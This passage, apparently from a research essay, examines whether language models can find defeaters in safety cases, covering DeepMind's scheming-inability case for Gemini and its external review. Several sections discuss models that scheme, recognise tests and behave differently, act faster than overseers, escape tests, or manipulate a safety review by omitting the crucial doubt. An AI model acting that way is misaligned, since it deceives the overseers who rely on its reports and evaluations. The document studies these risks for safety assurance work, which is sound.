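The paper's own baseline shows how little the classifier had to learn to reach 0.84. A program that gives every defeater a 2 and is right 92 per cent of the time has a recall of 0.92. The study averages precision over the three possible scores, weighted by how often each is the right answer. The program's precision is 0.92 on the 2s, which carry a weight of 0.92, and zero on the other scores, so its overall precision is 0.92 × 0.92, or 0.85. Plain logistic regression, the simplest classifier in the study, has the same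 recall and precision on *why* for cruise control. On the other three combinations of task and case, its precision is also the square of its recall, to within rounding.

Logistic regression therefore seems to have given every defeater the same score, yet its F1 averaged 0.83. The preferred classifier's F1 was about 0.01 higher.

A grader would be most useful if it could remove weak defeaters before an engineer reads them, but this one rated almost every defeater as good. It also learned to predict specificity scores, and AI-EA had already found that many specific defeaters don't convince the people who know the system. The developers' own decisions about which doubts were real would have been a better training target, although 43 confirmed defeaters is a small number to learn from.

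### The NASA review

Graydon and Lehman of NASA reviewed 14 works on using language models with assurance arguments, six of which proposed generating defeaters. Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the method worked. They concluded in 2025 that the studies "have not demonstrated efficacy".

They criticise the quizzes, whose answers are in online manuals, and tests that ask a model to reproduce something a human wrote. In the second kind, the examples were small ones from academic papers and the model may have seen them in its training data, so success is no evidence that it can handle a full safety argument.

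These objections apply unevenly. GPT-3.5's training data ends before 2023, when the collider case came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorised that answer key. Its training data may have included a good deal about the collider, because the case draws on public papers and reports, but a human expert would bring that knowledge too. Viger and colleagues also call the case medium-sized by industrial standards, so it is not a toy example. However, AI-EA's defeaters covered only nine fragments of its two cases, so doubts that depend on widely separated parts of an argument remain largely untested.

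Graydon and Lehman also question what the models are finding, because many published defeaters are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which safety engineers already look for by other means. *Defeater Cards*, by Gohar's group, distinguishes defeaters, which target weaknesses in the argument, from fault tree analysis, which looks for events that contribute to a hazard, and failure analysis, which looks at the consequences when something fails.

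In practice, the line between a fault in the system and a weakness in its safety case is blurred. An uncalibrated battery monitor weakens the drone's safety case, but a competent failure analysis should already have found it. If the test record is for a monitor that has since been replaced, nothing has failed and the drone may be safe, so only someone checking the argument would notice that the evidence is about the wrong monitor. A model adds more by finding the second kind of doubt, but neither the match rates nor AI-EA's percentages distinguish the two kinds.

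The review is most useful on the question of what baseline a model should have to beat. The obvious baseline is people working unaided, but Graydon and Lehman suggest another, which is engineers using a written checklist of common defeater patterns. If a language model works by absorbing such patterns, engineers could get some of the same benefit from the checklist, which is inexpensive and doesn't introduce components that the system doesn't have.

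AI-EA's user study addresses part of this criticism. Practitioners kept about a third of the model's suggestions, and the model raised doubts they hadn't thought of, which a quiz or answer key could not have shown. But the reported results don't compare the model with a checklist or a second reviewer. They also don't show how many of the added doubts led to a design change, more evidence or a withdrawn claim. A practitioner might add a defeater because it exposes a serious gap, or because it is reasonable and quick to answer. How a model's suggestions affect the reviewers' own thinking is a separate question.

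Nobody appears to have repeated the *CoDefeater* or AI-EA tests with models from 2025 or 2026 and published the results. The nearest later work is the reviews by Yu and colleagues, which had no answer key. The figures here therefore describe GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models are far more capable. Running *CoDefeater* again would not show how much better they are at this task, because they may have trained on the public answer key. A fair repeat would need an unpublished case and engineers who know the system well enough to judge which of the new doubts are real.

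## Using model-generated criticism on safety cases for advanced AI

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases too. Interest has grown since 2024, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. None of the experiments described so far used a safety case for frontier AI.

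*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses as its example a template with a typical top-level claim, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two smaller claims support it: that the model would not make attackers better at familiar kinds of cyberattack, and that it poses no risk of new kinds. This is an inability argument, because it depends on the model being unable to do the harm. A control argument relies on safeguards to prevent harm the model could otherwise do, and a trustworthiness argument relies on evidence that the model won't try to do harm.

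In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scheming model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that such a model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what setting it is operating in. DeepMind then uses test results to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

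Engineers can check a drone's battery monitor against a reference meter, but no comparable standard exists for measuring a model's stealth, so DeepMind gave the model tasks that stand in for the real ability. A critic can therefore accept every test score and still doubt the conclusion.

### Why developers need critics

Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn that a developer's confirmation bias can distort the evidence in a safety case as well as the argument. For example, a team that expects its model to be bad at hacking may pick test tasks that are unlikely to reveal the skill. They suggest appointing opponents to find flaws, as a prosecutor opposes a defence lawyer, so that the two sides' biases roughly cancel out. However, a company that decides whether to release its own model is ruling on its own safety case, whereas a court has a separate judge.

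Their search for defeaters has four steps:

1. The organisation picks a team with varied expertise, such as cybersecurity, safety engineering and frontier AI.
2. The team attacks its own argument. It can use checklists, automatic searches with language models, and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the case has failed and ask why.
3. Experts elsewhere in the organisation, who did not help to build the case, look for more defeaters.
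4. Outsiders do the same.

The team revises the case after each round of criticism. Language models are used only in the second step, as one aid among several, and people provide the independent criticism.

That criticism is slow. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and others report that six people each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's case. One claim they challenged was that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind used to infer that an AI would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers' best counter-example was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The fault was accidental and involved no stealth, but a deliberate one could presumably get through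 in the same way.

The reviewers' other main example is weaker because it falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying bad code.

DeepMind meant its case to cover Gemini's immediate successors for four months, so a three-month review would use up most of that time. This is probably the best reason to want a faster critic. Many of the doubts that the reviewers developed had occurred to someone in the team on a first reading, which suggests that a quick search can find many of them. Those with the most experience of AI and safety assurance noticed the most on that reading.

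### Defeaters from a worked case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini-based agent to write software for its robots. The paper adapts DeepMind's safety case and lists 18 defeaters to the result. One is that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond, in which case it would not need stealth. Another is that a model with situational awareness might recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would undermine the test evidence.

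People appear to have found these defeaters. The team collected them by checking the argument's logic, reviewing known objections to DeepMind's case, brainstorming as a group and drafting the new case. The team does not credit a language model with any of them.

The team also compared its case with government research on human insiders who betray their employers. The comparison raised further doubts, such as whether an agent could help a malicious employee gain access to restricted systems. A language model would have to do better than such comparisons to justify the extra work of checking its criticisms.

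### Deciding which doubts to investigate first

Under Assurance 2.0, a team must eventually deal with every open defeater, but finding one early can save work on parts of the case that will have to change.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues put defeaters that threaten the argument's logic first. Next come those that would force the widest changes to the system or the case if they proved true. The rest get a score:

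priority = (probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the chance that the defeater is true. Impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater, and effort is the relative work needed to resolve it. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a team can weight them differently.

Their example is a claim that the company would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. One defeater is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. The other is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With made-up values, the first scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the second scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team should investigate undetected attacks first.

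The formula is flawed because it adds probability to impact. A defeater that is 90 per cent likely to be true but has no effect on confidence would score 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 at the same effort as the first, and rank above both. Multiplying probability by impact would put it last. Barrett, Fox and colleagues notice that the impact values are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and recommend testing how much the weights change the ranking.

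They also tried using a language model to estimate the probabilities. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy produced an estimate, received a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions about real events, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often things happened.

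The panel then estimated the probability of eight defeaters to the cyber safety case. Seven of the estimates fell between 62 and 73 per cent, and repeated runs typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points, so the estimates did little to distinguish those defeaters. The panel gave a probability of 19 per cent to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, the extra training meant to bring out their abilities for testing.

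Barrett, Fox and colleagues value the method for being reproducible. But 50 copies of one model have the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Their success on news questions is also weak evidence that they can judge a defeater such as "aggregated scores miss real capabilities", because, unlike a news question, it has no set date when the answer will be known.

### Bloomfield's trial with two models

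In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025), Robin Bloomfield, one of the developers of Assurance 2.0, describes giving ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Pro the report of an engineering project called HARDENS. The models extracted the report's claims and then listed defeaters, or reasons to doubt those claims. Bloomfield compared the two lists.

The lists overlapped a good deal. Both included the possibility that links between the project's documents might be missing or wrong. Sometimes a point was general in one list and specific in the other. ChatGPT's list included the risk that an over-simplified model of a system can hide real defects, while Gemini's identified a particular model and what it might leave out, such as timing and hardware failures. Gemini's list also included doubts about the logic of the assurance case itself, and only ChatGPT's included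 the lack of version control.

Neither list contained the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although the models found the class it belonged to. The equivalent in the drone case would be raising "problems with the evidence" without noticing that the test record is for a monitor that has since been replaced. A knowledgeable engineer might get from the general doubt to the specific one, but that is the difficult step.

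This was one expert's judgement of one document, and Bloomfield presented it as a preliminary experiment. It is still useful because a model can find dozens of reasonable doubts but overlook the one that should stop a project, and counting good defeaters would not have revealed that omission.

### Estimating how many doubts both models missed

Bloomfield also tried to estimate how many defeaters were on neither list, with a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If half of a second catch has tags, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

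For two lists of defeaters, the estimate is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of defeaters on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one model lists 30 defeaters, another lists 20, and 10 are on both. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. The lists contain 40 different defeaters between them, so about 20 are missing. If 15 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 and the lists would contain 35 different defeaters, leaving about 5 missing.

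The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but language models learn from much of the same text, so they tend to find the same defeaters and miss the same ones. Suppose there are 60 defeaters, and shared training raises the number found by both searches from 10 to 15. The estimate of missing defeaters falls from 20 to 5, which would reassure the team, while the true number rises from 20 to 25.

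The estimated total also depends on which defeaters people count as the same. If they treat ChatGPT's general warning and Gemini's specific one as the same defeater, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. Bloomfield's full lists gave an estimated total of about 70, and the 20 most important defeaters gave about 30, but Bloomfield called the exercise speculation and the figures "not meaningful". Comparing a model's list with one that an engineer wrote beforehand would probably be better than comparing two models' lists, because an engineer and a model are more likely to miss different defeaters.

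### Whether false doubts do harm

Viger argues that invented defeaters cause only excess caution. This holds if an engineer who knows the system checks each suggestion, has time to do it properly, and has already searched for defeaters without the model. Bloomfield warns about what happens when those conditions fail.

The first is swamping, in which a long list of doubts hides the few that matter. Assurance 2.0 could make this worse, because every open defeater blocks the case. A company waiting to release a model would then have a strong reason to dismiss weak objections in bulk, and it could dismiss a serious one along with them.

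Bloomfield also warns that models write persuasively. A fluent paragraph about an unlikely failure may get more attention than an engineer's brief note about a likely one.

A model's list of defeaters can replace thinking, and this effect is the hardest to measure. Bloomfield found the process "somewhat addictive" and argues that people come to understand a system partly by struggling with its safety case. An engineer who spends a week looking for defeaters learns how the parts of the system depend on each other, and may not learn this by marking a model's suggestions as right or wrong. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose some checks that they have not yet tried, such as having decision-makers defend the case without automated help or respond to plausible but flawed text from a model.

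Viger's argument also applies only to raising doubts. If a model helps to rank or answer them, its mistakes can create false confidence. For example, if the GPT-4o-mini panel's figure of 19 per cent for scheming is too low, a team that relies on it will put off investigating a serious possibility.

Neither side has measured these effects. The engineers who tried Viger's tool found its suggestions easy to review, which is some evidence against swamping. But the study did not report whether they understood their systems better or worse afterwards.

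### Recording and resolving the doubts

A team that uses a model to find doubts needs to keep track of where each doubt came from and what happened to it. The people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case didn't use a model, but at the end of the project they found several significant doubts from their first reading that nobody had followed up.

*Defeater Cards* offers a standard form for this. Gohar's group at Iowa State reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 things to record, grouped under six questions. An invented card for the doubt about speed in the RobotCorp case might contain:

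| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who raised it? | A language model; an engineer who runs the code reviews confirmed it |
| What is the doubt? | The agent may release harmful code before anyone can stop it |
| When did it arise? | During the review of version 3 of the safety case |
| Where does it apply? | The claim that human reviewers catch harmful code |
| Why does it matter? | The agent submits changes in seconds and a review takes hours; severity high |
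| How did the team respond? | It now holds every change until a person approves it. Residual risk: people may approve code without reading it. Reopen if the number of changes doubles |

The "who" entry would let a later auditor see whether engineers accept or dismiss model-generated doubts too readily. The last entry is especially useful for AI systems, which developers update often, because the team can use it to see when an old answer may no longer hold.

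Completing full cards for a long list of defeaters would take a lot of work. Viger's team generated 171 defeaters, which would require 2,736 entries at 16 per card. A team could write full cards only for defeaters that survive a first check. For each one it dismisses, it could record just the source, the reason and the person responsible. The Iowa State group has shown that the cards can describe defeaters in two example systems, but has not yet studied whether they help users.

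### When the critic is also an AI model

A language model looking for defeaters in a safety case for advanced AI has few past failures to draw on. Engineers have long records of batteries and power supplies failing, but the record for frontier AI is much shorter. The record is growing, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions OpenAI models that escaped their tests and similar incidents at Anthropic. Models will probably be good at repeating published worries about AI and worse at anticipating a failure nobody has described, but nobody appears to have tested this.

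The other problem is that the critic may resemble the system it is assessing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of one of Anthropic's safety assessments, points out that many of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A model that misses a weakness in its own behaviour may also miss it when reviewing a safety case.

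A scheming model would be worse than a mistaken one. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an AI agent inside a company could manipulate the safety case or influence its review. If asked for defeaters, such a model could list 50 good ones and leave out the one that mattered. Viger's argument does not help here, because engineers who can reject a false doubt still cannot review one that the model left out. This too is a possibility inferred from the argument, and researchers have not observed it in a safety case review.

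Anthropic already uses its own models to review its safety documents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review written by Claude. Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, Slack messages and code. Anthropic has also published an assessment of whether a model behaves as intended (an alignment assessment), which includes a section called "Claude's review of this assessment".

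Internal access is an advantage. The people who reviewed DeepMind's case worked mainly from published documents and could not tell which Google teams would use the model or how anyone would oversee them. A model that can search a company's files might find that a safeguard described in the company's report is switched off. Outside reviewers, however, have the independence that Claude lacks when it reviews Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has done such reviews, including its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

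No laboratory, institute or outside evaluator appears to have published a trial measuring how well a model finds defeaters in a frontier AI safety case. DeepMind's case would be a good place to start, because the model's doubts could be compared with those listed in the outside review. The model's training data would have to end before April 2026, when the review came out, and people who know how Google uses Gemini would have to judge any doubts that the reviewers had not raised.
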